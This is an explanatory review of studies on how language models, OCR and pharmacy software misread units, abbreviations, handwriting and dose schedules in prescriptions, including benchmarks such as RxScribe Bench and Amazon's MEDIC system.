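A model can also get a dose wrong by a power of ten after reading every character correctly. The clearest evidence comes from *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026), which tested five open-weight models (models that anyone can download). Atta-Duncan wrote 3,600 short arithmetic problems and restated their numbers in equivalent forms: 0.5 as 1/2, 12 as "twelve", 2 metres as 200 centimetres. The right answer stayed the same, so any change in a model's accuracy came from the notation.

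Writing numbers as words made almost no difference. Fractions lowered the accuracy of four of the five models by about 6 to 9 percentage points. Changing the units barely affected three of the models and lowered the accuracy of a fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, by less than three points. But it lowered the accuracy of Mistral Small 4, a 2026 model from the French company Mistral, from 98.0% to 69.9%.

Of Mistral's 301 wrong answers on these problems, 265 were off by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by a factor of 100 and 99 by a factor of 1,000. In one problem, the model had to find the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long. It correctly multiplied 11 by 330 to get 3,630 centimetres, then gave its answer as 3,630 metres.

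A model can also make a thousandfold error when it calculates a dose. Four tablets of 250 micrograms contain 1,000 micrograms, which is 1 milligram. If a model was asked for the total in milligrams, calculated 1,000 and only changed the unit, it would report 1,000 milligrams. A person who reads µg as mg causes the same overdose, but here the model has read the unit correctly and failed to convert the number.

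The test problems were artificial and not medical, so they still differ from prescriptions. Most of the errors came from two of the four problem types that involved a change of units. Atta-Duncan also ran Mistral with its reasoning mode switched off, and its typical answer to these problems was only 11 tokens long. It might do better if it could write out its working. The test didn't include trailing zeros or missing leading zeros, so it provides no evidence about "1.0 mg" or ".5 mg".

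Language models make related errors with units in medical calculations. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) divides them into three types: failing to convert a value, converting it wrongly, and misunderstanding the unit's label. Its example of an unconverted value is a creatinine result, a measure of kidney function, of 134 µmol/L used in a formula that requires mg/dL, which makes the value about 88 times too large. Models can also convert when they shouldn't. In *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026), which mostly tested small models, the remaining failures included unit conversions that the models invented for values already supplied. A library of validated calculators made no errors on the 440 cases it covered.

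Once a wrong conversion is in the text, a model may build on it. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted faulty unit conversions in models' step-by-step reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large were largely unaffected, but the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini accepted a planted value and carried it through to its final answer. Models often checked their work after an arithmetic mistake but frequently passed over unit errors without comment. Many of the questions didn't specify a unit for the answer, so some of the apparent errors may have been legitimate choices of unit.

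This suggests that extracting a dose is safer when the model doesn't have to convert it. If the note says "250 micrograms" and the output form accepts an amount and a unit, the model only has to copy them. If the form accepts only milligrams, the model has to convert the dose, which a person reading the same note might not need to do.

The software around a model can also misread notation. Atta-Duncan's scoring program initially marked wrong 99.5% of Mistral's answers to the problems in scientific notation, because it couldn't read numbers like "1.494 x 10^4". The corrected program marked 99.6% of them right. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) tested a phone app, one version of which made five dosing errors, all introduced by a step that checked the numbers. In one case, the step doubled a dose of atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, after picking up the "BD"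 (twice daily) from a neighbouring line for metformin.

### When the model writes the notation

Models also write directions, and a person usually reads them on a screen or label. That person can still misread characters that a model can easily tell apart.

In the summer of 2025, Henry, Xu and colleagues, in *Large language models management of medications*, gave GPT-4o the names of 38 drugs and asked it to write an order for each, once in prescription shorthand and once in full. The prompt included five examples. Two pharmacists checked the results. Of the 38 orders, 25 (65.8%) had neither medication errors nor abbreviation errors. Six had a medication error and eight had an inappropriate or nonstandard abbreviation, so one order must have had both.

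GPT-4o used some abbreviations that are already listed as sources of human error. It wrote "OU" for both eyes, which people have confused with "AU" (each ear), and "SC" for subcutaneous, which people have misread as "SL" (under the tongue). It also shortened "tablet" to "T" and "place" to "Pl".

It also invented an abbreviation, "QIDAC". Henry and colleagues interpret this as "four times daily with meals" and point out that people don't usually eat four meals a day. AC normally means *before* meals, so even the intended timing is uncertain. ISMP's list can't include newly invented abbreviations, so a filter that blocks only the listed ones would let QIDAC through.

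The medication errors are less relevant here, because GPT-4o had to choose a treatment from the drug's name instead of copying a prescriber's order, but one shows how notation can hide a contradiction. The order for diphenoxylate with atropine, a treatment for diarrhoea, gave the dose as 5 mg/0.05 mg and the amount as "1 T". Each tablet contains half that dose, so a patient who followed the tablet count would take half the stated dose.

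The sample had only 38 orders, so the true share of clean ones could plausibly be from about 50% to 79%. The task also encouraged abbreviations by asking for shorthand, and OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-4o with newer models. The result shows that a model can reproduce hazardous notation, but not how often current models do so or whether simply telling them to write everything in full would prevent it.

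A program can add risky notation even when the model doesn't. Many programs store doses as decimal numbers and print 1 as "1.0". The two values are equal, so an automatic comparison wouldn't detect an error, but a nurse who missed the decimal point would read 10.

### Verdicts on notation

No one seems to have published a test of how often a model reading typed text turns "4U" into 40, or "1.0 mg" into 10 mg. Typed text removes the visual trigger for misreading by shape, which is a good reason to expect few of these errors.

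Older models usually chose the right meaning of an ambiguous abbreviation when the context made it clear. Nobody appears to have measured what current models do with HS or D/C when the context doesn't settle the meaning, which is when people have the most trouble.

Tenfold and thousandfold errors also arise when a unit conversion fails. The best evidence comes from one model's results on problems unrelated to medicine.

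The human error of writing hazardous abbreviations *recurs* in at least one language model. When asked for shorthand, GPT-4o used some of the abbreviations that ISMP has spent years asking people to avoid.

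## Handwritten and photographed prescriptions

A model given a photograph of a handwritten prescription, rather than typed text, has to work out which characters the doctor meant, as a pharmacist would. Patient Safety Learning's *Handwritten outpatient prescriptions* (2025) cites estimates that only 2% of NHS hospitals have dedicated electronic systems for outpatient prescribing and that most outpatient prescriptions are handwritten. By contrast, more than 95% of GPs' prescriptions are electronic.

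### How well people read handwriting

Brits, Botha and colleagues (2017), in *Illegible handwriting and other prescription errors on prescriptions at National District Hospital*, measured how often hospital staff misread ordinary prescriptions. They took one prescription from each of 20 doctors at a South African hospital, confirmed the contents with the prescriber, and had five doctors, five nurses and five pharmacists read all 20 aloud. The doctors read a median of 87.8% correctly, the nurses 81.8% and the pharmacists 75%.

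A fifth of the readers misread a 4 mg injection of lorazepam, a sedative, as 40 mg, which the researchers describe as a lethal dose. Two thirds read 750 mg of the antibiotic cefuroxime as 250 mg. Abbreviated drug names, such as HCTZ for hydrochlorothiazide, contributed to 60% of the name errors, while generic names written in full caused only one error.

The researchers had expected the pharmacists to do best. They suggest that the pharmacists did worst because most were new to the hospital and had not worked with its doctors for long. The doctors said they recognised the handwriting and knew the drugs and doses.

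Fewer errors reach patients' records than this test might suggest. Hartel, Staub and colleagues (2011) found documentation errors in 3.5% of 1,934 drug orders in *High incidence of medication documentation errors in a Swiss university hospital*. Yet *Processing medical data*, a review that summarises the study, reports that the handwriting was bad or unreadable in 56% of cases. Ward staff know the patient and can ask the prescriber, which probably prevents many misreadings.

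When handwriting is bad enough, people often decline to answer. Modi, Khumalo and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Illegible Prescriptions on Dispensing Practice*, showed 59 South African pharmacy staff and students five prescriptions chosen for their illegibility. The participants identified 20% of the drug names correctly, got 13% wrong and answered "unsure" for 62%. Some of the wrong answers were far from the original. For example, 7% of participants read Prexum, a blood pressure drug, as diazepam or lorazepam.

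South African rules require pharmacy staff to contact the prescriber when a prescription is ambiguous, and never to guess. In the survey, 80% said they did this, although 32% were hesitant to call. One pharmacy assistant described looking for patterns. A local doctor, for example, always prescribed the same antibiotic with the same probiotic and nasal spray. Knowing these patterns helps a reader make out bad handwriting, but it can also lead them to see the usual drug when the doctor wrote a different one.

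### Two routes from photograph to text

Software can read a photographed prescription in two ways. In the older way, an optical character recognition (OCR) program finds each line of writing, crops it and converts it into text. A language model then extracts the medicines from that text, usually without seeing the photograph. If the OCR program misreads "4 mg" as "40 mg", the language model receives "40 mg" with no indication that it was misread.

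The newer method uses a vision-language model, which converts the image into numerical data and processes it with the model's instructions. The model can use the page layout and surrounding words to identify an unclear character. However, it may not produce intermediate text, which makes it harder to tell whether a wrong dose came from misreading the digits or from assigning them to the wrong drug.

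*RxLens* (Jagatap, Merugu and Comar, 2025) compared OCR with a language model that read the images directly, for an online pharmacy at Amazon. On 1,469 handwritten prescriptions, Amazon's OCR service captured 80.6% of the medicine names and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet captured 54.1%. Later steps lost more names. The finished system, which used OCR, suggested the right product first for only 38.4% of the handwritten medicines. Showing the language model similar names from the pharmacy's catalogue helped it correct errors, such as "Dislar" for "Deslor".

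Claude 3 Sonnet dates from 2024, and vision-language models have improved since. In *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), such models did better than traditional OCR on scanned, handwritten forms for cognitive and behavioural assessments. The paper's system accepts a result when its outputs agree and sends disagreements to a person. Assessment forms are probably easier to read than prescriptions, though, because they have a fixed layout.

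A vision-language model's knowledge of language can also cause it to misread text. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) argues that the expectations that help these models read well may also lead them to silently correct imperfect text. According to *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025), models that read meaningful words accurately can fail when those words are replaced with meaningless ones. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026) describes a test for this in Greek and Arabic, which scrambles the letters within words and checks whether the model copies the nonsense or "repairs" it into real words. A regional brand name is much like a nonsense word to a model that has rarely seen it, but none of these papers tested drug names.

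### Four models on 200 Indian prescriptions

Somil, Saini and colleagues (2026) carried out the most detailed test of vision-language models on real prescriptions, *RxScribe Bench*. They collected 200 images from outpatient clinics in India and removed the patients' identifying details. Two people independently transcribed each image and labelled every field as clear, partly legible, blurred or absent. Their entries were identical 96% of the time, and a reviewer resolved the disagreements.

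Four models then read each image three times, for 2,400 readings in all. Each model received only the image and a list of fields to fill in. For each medicine, the fields were the name as written, a corrected name if necessary, the active ingredient, frequency, duration, dosage form and timing relative to meals. The list had no separate field for strength, so the benchmark cannot show how often a model reads 4 mg as 40 mg.

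The researchers separately reported correctness, fabrication, willingness to answer, and robustness to difficult handwriting. This table gives the correctness scores for medicines and for everything else on the sheet, then the scores for clear and difficult fields of all kinds.

| Model | Medicine table | Other fields | Clear fields | Difficult fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 57.8% | 77.8% | 69.5% | 49.2% |
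| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.1% | 78.9% | 69.5% | 51.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 49.5% | 78.9% | 64.0% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.1% | 75.6% | 65.2% | 46.4% |

#### What the medicine scores mean

The models scored 20 to 29 points lower on the medicine table than on the other fields. Part of that gap comes from the grading, because medicine fields were graded pass or fail, while the other fields could earn partial credit for a close reading.

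Suppose a sheet has ten fields and a model fills in eight, six perfectly and two with small spelling mistakes. If each misspelled field earns half credit, the total credit is 7, so precision is 7/8, recall is 7/10 and F1 is 0.78. If the misspelled fields earn nothing, precision is 6/8, recall is 6/10 and F1 is 0.67. The stricter grading lowers F1 by 11 points for the same reading. Somil and colleagues say that the lower medicine scores reflect the grading rules at least as much as any difference in reading accuracy. A score of 47–58% therefore doesn't mean that the models got the drug wrong about half the time.

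Over 600 readings, each model produced between 446 and 600 medication fabrications, or roughly 0.7 to 1 per reading, but most were wrong active ingredients rather than invented drugs. Indian prescriptions usually give only a brand name, so the model had to supply the ingredient from its own knowledge, and the benchmark counted a wrong ingredient as a fabrication. The published totals don't separate these errors from wholly invented drugs.

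A wrong ingredient is dangerous if a later program uses it to check for allergies or interactions, but the model was asked for an ingredient that wasn't written on the page. A system that copied the brand name and looked up the ingredient in a drug database would avoid many of these errors if it read the brand name correctly.

#### Difficult handwriting and blank fields

Scores were 16 to 20 points lower on difficult fields than on clear ones. These scores count a skipped field as wrong, because the human transcribers had been able to read it. Counting only attempted fields raises the scores for difficult fields to 58–63%, but it also favors models that skip the hardest ones. Muse Spark 1.2 attempted the fewest fields and narrowly scored highest by that measure.

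The models were somewhat more cautious with bad handwriting, attempting 76–81% of the difficult fields compared with 86–89% of the clear ones. But they also filled in fields that were blank on the prescription. GPT-5.6 did this for 7% of blank fields, Muse Spark 1.2 for 9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro for 17% and Claude Opus 5 for 21%. The two models that attempted the largest share of difficult fields also filled in the most blanks.

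The pharmacy staff in Modi's survey could choose "unsure", but RxScribe Bench gave a model the same score for leaving a hard-to-read field blank as for filling it in wrongly. That is a reasonable way to measure reading, but in a pharmacy a missing answer can prompt a phone call that a plausible wrong answer may not.

Newer models have come out since the test, but nobody seems to have published their results on this benchmark. The ranking of the four models is also uncertain, because the test used 200 prescriptions and several of the margins were narrow.

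### Finding where a phone app loses medicines

An overall score like RxScribe Bench's doesn't show which part of a system failed. In *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?*, Ilan Jayaraman traced each missing medicine to the step that lost it. His app runs entirely on a phone, so the photograph never leaves the device. The original version worked in five steps:

1. An OCR program reads the photograph and gives the whole page a confidence score.
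2. If the score is below 0.87, the app rejects the photograph and asks for another.
3. A very small language model, with 270 million parameters, extracts the medicines from the text.
4. A set of fixed rules removes medicines that the text does not support and checks the numbers.
5. The app displays each remaining medicine as a suggestion, which the user can turn into a reminder or dismiss.

Jayaraman wrote 15 fictional prescriptions, printed six and copied nine by hand, and used 49 photographs of them. The app had 76 medicines to find, counting each medicine once per photograph. He saved the photographs and the OCR text so that he could run different versions of the app on the same input. His earlier tests, on separate sets of photographs, had suggested that a better OCR program found fewer medicines. The effect disappeared when both programs read the same photographs, and he withdrew the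 claim.

The original app found 6 of the 76 medicines (8%), all on typed sheets, and missed all 45 handwritten ones. It rejected the photographs containing 30 of these, and the names of another 13 did not appear in the OCR text. Only two reached the language model in readable form, so changing the model alone could hardly have helped.

On typed sheets, the language model caused 22 of the 25 misses. In 16 of these, it treated text from the header, the clinic's details or the advice section as a drug, and in the other six it gave a word such as "Cap." (capsule) instead of a drug name.

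#### The source check and the number rule

A source check keeps an output only if the original text supports it. Jayaraman's version required the drug name to appear in the OCR text on a line that looked like a prescription, with a dose or dosage form. Other rules blocked common non-drug words and the example drugs in the model's instructions. Without these rules, the app made 45 suggestions that matched no medicine on the prescription. The rules reduced these to one, a garbled name for the painkiller aceclofenac, without removing any correct drug.

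This result is impressive, but there were only six correct drugs to lose. The comparison also turned on the confidence threshold, which rejects whole photographs, so the rules may not explain the whole result. When Jayaraman later improved the OCR, the check did remove correct drugs. The model wrote "Nitrofurantoin", the correct spelling of an antibiotic, but the OCR text had "Nitrofurantonin", and the check required an exact match. Allowing small spelling differences restored some correct names but also let through another garbled one.

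The rule for numbers did more harm. It replaced the model's frequency and duration with values found within 50 characters of the drug's name, a distance that often reached into the next line. This is how it doubled the atorvastatin dose mentioned earlier. Across three variations of the app, the rule caused seven of the eight dosing errors on correctly named drugs. It also corrected some fields, so testing a safeguard requires counting both the errors it fixes and the errors it introduces.

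#### The redesign

A more basic fault in the OCR step was that the app cut out each line of writing as an upright rectangle. If the handwriting sloped, the rectangle was mostly empty paper, and the OCR program could read it as blank. Jayaraman changed the app to use rectangles tilted to follow the line. He also replaced the small language model with a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model, which reread the prescription lines from the image before extracting the medicines. The table shows the effect of each change on the 45 handwritten medicines.

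| Version | Names present in the text | Medicines found | Found with no confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Tilted rectangles | 34 | 1 | 2 |
| Tilted rectangles, new model extracts | 34 | 12 | 24 |
| Tilted rectangles, new model rereads and extracts | 42 | 20 | 41 |

Tilted rectangles made 20 more names readable, but the small model still named the clinic or doctor instead of the drug. The new model found many more medicines in the same text. By the last version, the confidence threshold accounted for 21 of the 25 misses. It checks the average confidence across the whole page, so it can reject a page whose drug names are readable and accept one whose drug line is garbled.

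The redesign raised recall across typed and handwritten sheets from 8% to 67% (51 of 76), and none of its suggestions named a drug that wasn't on the prescription. Jayaraman also restricted the number rule to each drug's own line, which cut the new version's dosing errors from 12 to 3. However, reading a photograph took about a minute, up from about 12 seconds.

These percentages are weak evidence of how the app would perform elsewhere. Jayaraman wrote all the handwriting himself, used one phone, and designed the changes after studying the failures on the same photographs. He had no separate set of prescriptions to test the new version on. The study is more useful as evidence of how medicines get lost, because other developers can look for the same faults, such as the blank rectangles and the number rule that reaches into the next line.

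### Whether errors of shape return

*Comparative evaluation of handwriting recognition by large language models* (Jacobs, Beca and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison between human and machine readers. Thirty-three pharmacists and pharmacy technicians at a Dutch hospital each copied a list of ten medicines in their usual handwriting. Three OpenAI models then read photographs of the lists, scoring up to 40 points per list for names, doses, frequencies and routes. The median score was 34 for GPT-4o-mini, 38 for GPT-4o and 38.5 for GPT-4.1.

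A panel of ten people also rated how legible each list was. Their ratings correlated with GPT-4.1's scores at 0.655, so the model tended to score lower on handwriting that people found harder to read. The scores were much higher than in RxScribe Bench, but the tasks were different. These writers were copying a list for a study, and a misspelled drug name still earned half a point.

GPT-4.1 sometimes misread 500 mg of ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic, as 30 mg. Ciprofloxacin doesn't come in that strength, and the model changed the drug to gliclazide, which treats diabetes. Jacobs and colleagues think it changed the drug to fit the dose. If they are right, the error is especially hard to catch, because a pharmacist who sees only the output sees a drug and a dose that go together.

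Misreading poor handwriting therefore *recurs* when a model reads an image. Models do worse on writing that people find difficult, and like people, they get doses and drug names wrong. Replacing ciprofloxacin with gliclazide is a wrong-drug error that *recurs in another form*, because the two names look nothing alike and a misread number appears to have triggered the error.

The misreadings on ISMP's list, such as a U read as a zero or a faint decimal point missed, remain untested. RxScribe Bench had no field for strength, and Jayaraman counted only wrong frequencies and durations as dosing errors. Jacobs and colleagues scored doses but didn't report how often a model added a zero or missed a decimal point.

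## Matching each dose and schedule to the right drug

A technician can read every character of a prescription correctly and still get the directions wrong when rewriting them for the patient. The standard example is methotrexate, which people with rheumatoid arthritis take once a week. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the case of "take 20 mg by mouth once weekly" retyped as "once daily". The patient then takes seven times the intended amount, which can cause a severe shortage of blood cells and even death.

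### How directions change in retyping

A technician who rewrites "500 mg before procedure" as the clearer "take one tablet by mouth before procedure" has to add a route and convert milligrams into tablets, and can make a mistake in either step.

Pais and colleagues examined 795 errors in directions that pharmacists at Amazon Pharmacy had caught and sent back. The most common kind involved additional details, such as the reason for treatment or the time of day. Errors in dose and frequency came next.

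Fatigue is one cause of human error. Stanford University's *AI ‘copilot’ reduces prescription errors that put patients at risk* cites unpublished research by the paediatrician Daniel Tawfik, who found that a health worker's risk of error rises by about 3% for every five hours worked. Mohsen Bayati, one of Pais's co-authors, says that models, by contrast, might turn "weekly" into "daily" because training barely penalises such a small change in wording.

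Some standard scores for generated text have the same weakness. One of them, BLEU, counts how many runs of one, two, three and four words in the output also appear in a reference text. If a model writes "take 20 mg by mouth once daily" instead of "once weekly", it gets 6 of 7 single words right, 5 of 6 pairs, 4 of 5 triples and 3 of 4 runs of four. BLEU is the geometric mean of these fractions:

(6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4)^(1/4) = (3/7)^(1/4) ≈ 0.81

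Pais and colleagues note that people consider a BLEU score above 0.7 close to human performance in some tasks. A potentially fatal direction would easily score higher than that.

### Right values, wrong drug

A technician who enters one prescription at a time has only one drug to match the dose to, but a model that reads a clinic note may find ten drugs in a paragraph. For example, doctors often prescribe folic acid with methotrexate to reduce its side effects, so a note might say "methotrexate 15 mg PO once weekly, folic acid 1 mg PO once daily." A model that swapped the two schedules would record methotrexate as once daily and folic acid as once weekly.

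| | Methotrexate | Folic acid |
|---|---|---|
| Note | 15 mg by mouth, weekly | 1 mg by mouth, daily |
| Model's output | 15 mg by mouth, daily | 1 mg by mouth, weekly |

The model copied every value correctly, so looking up each value separately in the note would reveal no errors. A score that pools the fields would also be perfect, because both drugs' names, doses, routes and frequencies are in the note. But both prescriptions are wrong when each is scored as a whole.

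Researchers recognised this problem long before chatbots. *A cascade of classifiers for extracting medication information from discharge summaries* (2011) describes a task in which programs had to link every dosage, route, frequency, duration and reason to exactly one drug name. In one example, the reason for taking nitroglycerin, the route and the drug's name are on three successive lines, with the name last. A program that assumed details always follow the name would miss the reason and route or link them to another drug.

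Lists can be just as difficult. *Replicating medication trend studies using ad hoc information extraction* gives a line from a German discharge letter that lists three drugs separated only by commas. The first, Delix, has a strength of 10 mg, and the last, Mono-Mack, 20. Belok zok, between them, has no strength, only the schedule "1/2-0-0", which means half a tablet in the morning and none at midday or in the evening. A careless reader could give Belok zok the strength of either neighbour. The researchers' software split the line into separate instructions before extracting anything.

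The clearest example of a language model making this kind of mistake involves diseases rather than drugs. In *Extracting Multifaceted Characteristics of Patients With Chronic Disease Comorbidity*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used ZuoyiGPT, a Chinese medical model, to extract information from the records of a community health centre in Beijing. When a record listed high blood lipids in 2013 and a stroke in 2008, the model could swap the two years. The researchers found that the names of the diseases did not cause the swaps, and suggested putting each disease on its own line. The model also sometimes attributed a sibling's illness to a parent. Adding an instruction to distinguish siblings from parents worked better than deleting the text about siblings.

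Ordinary software can make the same mistake, as Jayaraman's phone app did when its number rule gave atorvastatin the schedule for metformin.

A system can also assign a value to the right drug but put it in the wrong field. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) describes a program that extracted doses from US drug labels by matching text patterns. It sometimes recorded a maintenance dose as the maximum dose, or an adult dose as a child's. The program was not a language model, but its errors show why checking whether a number appears in the source is not enough.

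### Accuracy for names and for doses

Studies that score each field separately tend to find that doses are harder to extract than names. On 200 records annotated by medical experts, ZuoyiGPT had an F1 score of 98.96% for drug names and 84.98% for dosages. Zhang and colleagues found that dosages accounted for 119 of the model's 174 formatting errors and 50 of its 131 missed items. In a typical formatting error, the model repeated the drug's name where the dose should have been, so the table had no dose. Only four dosage errors were values that contradicted the record. Most of the gap between names and doses therefore came from missing or badly formatted doses rather than misread ones.

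The study is less informative about whether the model linked each dose to the right drug. It gives a combined F1 score of 92.64% for drug and dosage, which is higher than the score for dosage alone. That is hard to explain if a pair counted as correct only when both the drug and the dosage were correct. The researchers also tested seven general-purpose models on 100 patients, and each model scored the same on drug names as on dosages, with DeepSeek and Qwen scoring 100% on both. These matching scores suggest that the researchers may have counted each drug and its dose as one item.

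*Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking* (2026) found a wider gap between drug names and dosages in text written by patients. The best F1 score for drug names was 0.969, from GPT-4.1-mini. For dosages, scores ranged from 0.523 for GPT-5-nano to 0.751 for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers think the difference is probably due to the varied ways patients describe their doses. Prescribers' notes are more regular. All of these models are also well behind the current best.

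An average over all fields can hide such a gap. In *Medication Information Extraction Using Local Large Language Models*, Richter-Pechanski, Seiferling and colleagues (2025) trained open models to extract drugs and link them to their details. They used German cardiology letters and the English n2c2 2018 collection, an older benchmark of discharge summaries. On the German letters, a version of Meta's Llama beat earlier methods by 16% in F1 averaged over all fields, but that figure doesn't show how much of the gain was in doses. On the English summaries, they highlight gains of 10% for adverse drug events and 6% for the reasons for treatment. OpenBioLLM, a model with medical training, often fabricated information or failed to follow the required format.

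#### Orders in conversation

In the MEDIQA-OE 2025 shared task, teams competed on the same data to extract medical orders from conversations between doctors and patients. The test conversations averaged about 100 turns. For each order, a system had to give the type (medication, laboratory test, imaging or follow-up), a description, the reason and the supporting turns, which the organisers called provenance. Karim and Uzuner (2025), in *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-OE 2025*, report these F1 scores for the two leading teams and for their own system, which came fifth of 17.

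| Team | Type | Description | Provenance | Reason | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WangLab | 81.45% | 66.77% | 63.04% | 29.49% | 60.19% |
| silver_shaw | 74.74% | 64.06% | 60.44% | 41.30% | 60.14% |
| MasonNLP | 50.91% | 39.05% | 41.32% | 19.78% | 37.76% |

The systems were much better at recognising that a doctor had ordered a medicine than at finding out why. However, the task did not score dose separately. Any dose was part of the description, which the organisers scored by the words it shared with the correct answer. By that measure, writing "once daily" instead of "once weekly" in the methotrexate direction would still score 86%.

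Provenance is more useful for catching values attached to the wrong drug, because a checker can use it to find the sentences where the doctor named the drug and gave the dose. Karim and Uzuner raised their provenance score from 30.32% to 41.32% by adding one worked example to Llama 4's instructions.

#### Combining the dose with the schedule

Another approach is to ask the model for the average daily dose, which depends on both the amount and the frequency. Methotrexate at 20 mg a week averages about 2.9 mg a day, so a model that read "weekly" as "daily" would wrongly answer 20 mg. *Structuring medication signeturs as a language regression task* tested OpenAI's GPT-4 this way on 702 prescriptions for hydroxychloroquine and 22,104 for prednisone, two drugs that often have complicated directions. Given 100 examples, GPT-4 was correct to one significant digit on 94% of the hydroxychloroquine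 directions and 95% of the prednisone ones. Many of its errors were on ambiguous directions that human annotators disagreed about.

Some directions don't contain enough information to calculate a daily dose. *Approaches for extracting daily dosage from free-text prescription signatures in heart failure* kept such directions in its data, so a program also had to recognise when there was no answer.

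#### A 2026 test on discharge summaries

Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence in *MIMIC-Note-Extract*. They converted 300,720 discharge summaries from MIMIC, a widely used collection of hospital records, into tables. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap and fast model, extracted the medicines. Processing the discharge medications cost €581, or about a fifth of a cent per patient.

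Three doctors checked the model's output for a sample of 171 cases against the original text. The model was right on 97.2% of the items in the discharge medication lists and 99.3% of those in the lists of medicines on admission. But only 84.8% of patients' discharge lists were entirely correct, because a list contains about ten medicines and a single mistake makes the list incorrect.

These figures exclude the 24% of judgments on discharge medicines that the doctors marked as ambiguous. That share depended largely on how strictly each doctor used the label. If a note didn't give a medicine's strength, one doctor routinely marked the extraction as ambiguous while the others approved it.

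The doctors recorded 13 wrong attributes, such as an incorrect dose or frequency, in 2,281 judgments on discharge medicines. In one case, the order in the note was for a single 40 mg dose of furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid, but the model recorded one dose a day with no end date. Many patients take furosemide daily, so someone reading only the table would have little reason to question the entry.

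The doctors classed another error as a change of meaning. A calcium supplement was listed as containing 500 mg of calcium, with "1,250mg" in brackets after it. Calcium carbonate is 40% calcium by weight, so 1,250 mg of the compound supplies 500 mg of calcium. The model recorded 1,250 mg as the dose. It had copied the number correctly and attached it to the right drug, but the number was the weight of the calcium carbonate, not of the calcium.

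Schwethelm and colleagues don't report how many wrong attributes came from a neighbouring drug. Models larger than Flash-Lite would probably make fewer errors, but no one seems to have published results on this task for the strongest models of late 2026.

### MEDIC at Amazon Pharmacy

Pais and colleagues, a group from Amazon and two universities, built a system called MEDIC (medication direction copilot) that restricts what the language model can do. It suggests directions to the technician in three stages:

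1. Hundreds of pharmacy rules clean up the prescriber's text and expand its abbreviations.
2. A small language model labels the parts of the direction, such as the dose, route and frequency. It marks words that are already there and does not write new ones.
3. A program assembles the labelled parts into a standard sentence. It uses a drug catalogue to fill some gaps and stops if the result looks unsafe.

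MEDIC handles one prescription at a time and receives the drug's identity separately, so it cannot attach a dose to the wrong drug in the way a model reading a whole note can.

To train the model, pharmacy specialists labelled about 1,000 real directions. The researchers then recombined the parts into 10,000 artificial ones, which raised F1 from about 0.70 to above 0.99. On another 10,000 artificial directions, the model mislabelled six of 160,484 parts, four of them frequencies. But the researchers generated the test directions in the same way as the training ones, so real prescriptions would be harder.

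#### What stops a suggestion

Any of five conditions stops MEDIC from making a suggestion:

- A part conflicts with the catalogue, such as "apply" for a tablet.
- The model finds more than one value for the same part, as in "one tablet in the morning and two at bedtime".
- There is a dose but no verb, for a drug that needs one.
- There is no frequency.
- There is no dose for a tablet or capsule.

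These rules blocked about 20% of suggestions, a figure that Amazon rounded to the nearest multiple of 20 to protect confidential data. The rules are good at catching missing and contradictory information, but a weekly dose mislabelled as daily would contain every required part, so it would get through unless the catalogue listed the right frequency for that drug.

#### The comparison on 1,200 prescriptions

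The researchers compared MEDIC with two systems that wrote the whole direction themselves. One was T5, an older language model that they trained on 1.5 million pairs of prescribers' and pharmacists' directions. The other was Anthropic's Claude 2.1, a general-purpose model from 2023 that received up to ten examples. Reviewers counted the suggestions that would have caused a near miss if a technician had used them.

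| Comparison with MEDIC | Ratio of near misses | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| T5, all prescriptions | 1.51 | 1.03–2.31 |
| Best version of Claude, all prescriptions | 4.38 | 3.13–6.64 |
| T5, only where MEDIC made a suggestion | 0.58 | 0.33–0.92 |

MEDIC outperformed T5 only because it withheld suggestions on harder prescriptions, where T5 kept producing directions with misleadingly high confidence. On the prescriptions where MEDIC did make a suggestion, T5 had 42% fewer near misses than MEDIC. The comparison also slightly favours MEDIC because a blocked suggestion counts as no error, even though a technician then has to type the direction and may make a mistake.

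The difference between MEDIC and T5 in dose and frequency errors alone was not statistically significant. Pharmacists judged that Claude had 5.87 times as many clinically severe near misses as MEDIC, with a wide interval of 2.1 to 19.0. In one, Claude added a bedtime dose of insulin, which could have been fatal.

In December 2023 the researchers also gave ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and Google's Gemini Pro a few invented but realistic directions. Both models, like Claude, wrongly added "by mouth" to one of them. Details about the drug improved their answers, but they still got some difficult cases wrong. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the ratios are mainly of historical interest.

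#### The live test

MEDIC then replaced the pharmacy's existing software, a mixture of rules and machine learning, for a trial period. Near misses involving directions fell by 33%, with a 95% interval of 26% to 40%. (AHRQ PSNet's *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, a summary on a US government patient safety site, misprints the reduction as 3%.) Technicians accepted 28.5% more of the suggestions and edited 44.3% fewer of those they accepted. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, other changes at the pharmacy could account for part of the fall in near misses.

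During the trial, MEDIC also compared the directions technicians typed with the prescriber's original directions and warned the technicians when the meaning differed. In an earlier test on the 795 errors that pharmacists had caught, it flagged 95.1%. Every direction in that test contained an error, so the result doesn't show how often MEDIC would raise a false alarm. Its accuracy in live use was different, which the researchers attribute to unpredictable human behaviour, system limitations and poor data.

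#### What near misses can show

A near miss is an error that somebody caught, so the number of near misses depends on how many errors people make and how many pharmacists notice. Suppose technicians make 100 errors and pharmacists catch 90. If pharmacists grow less watchful and catch only 60 out of 100, near misses fall by a third, but errors that reach patients rise from 10 to 40.

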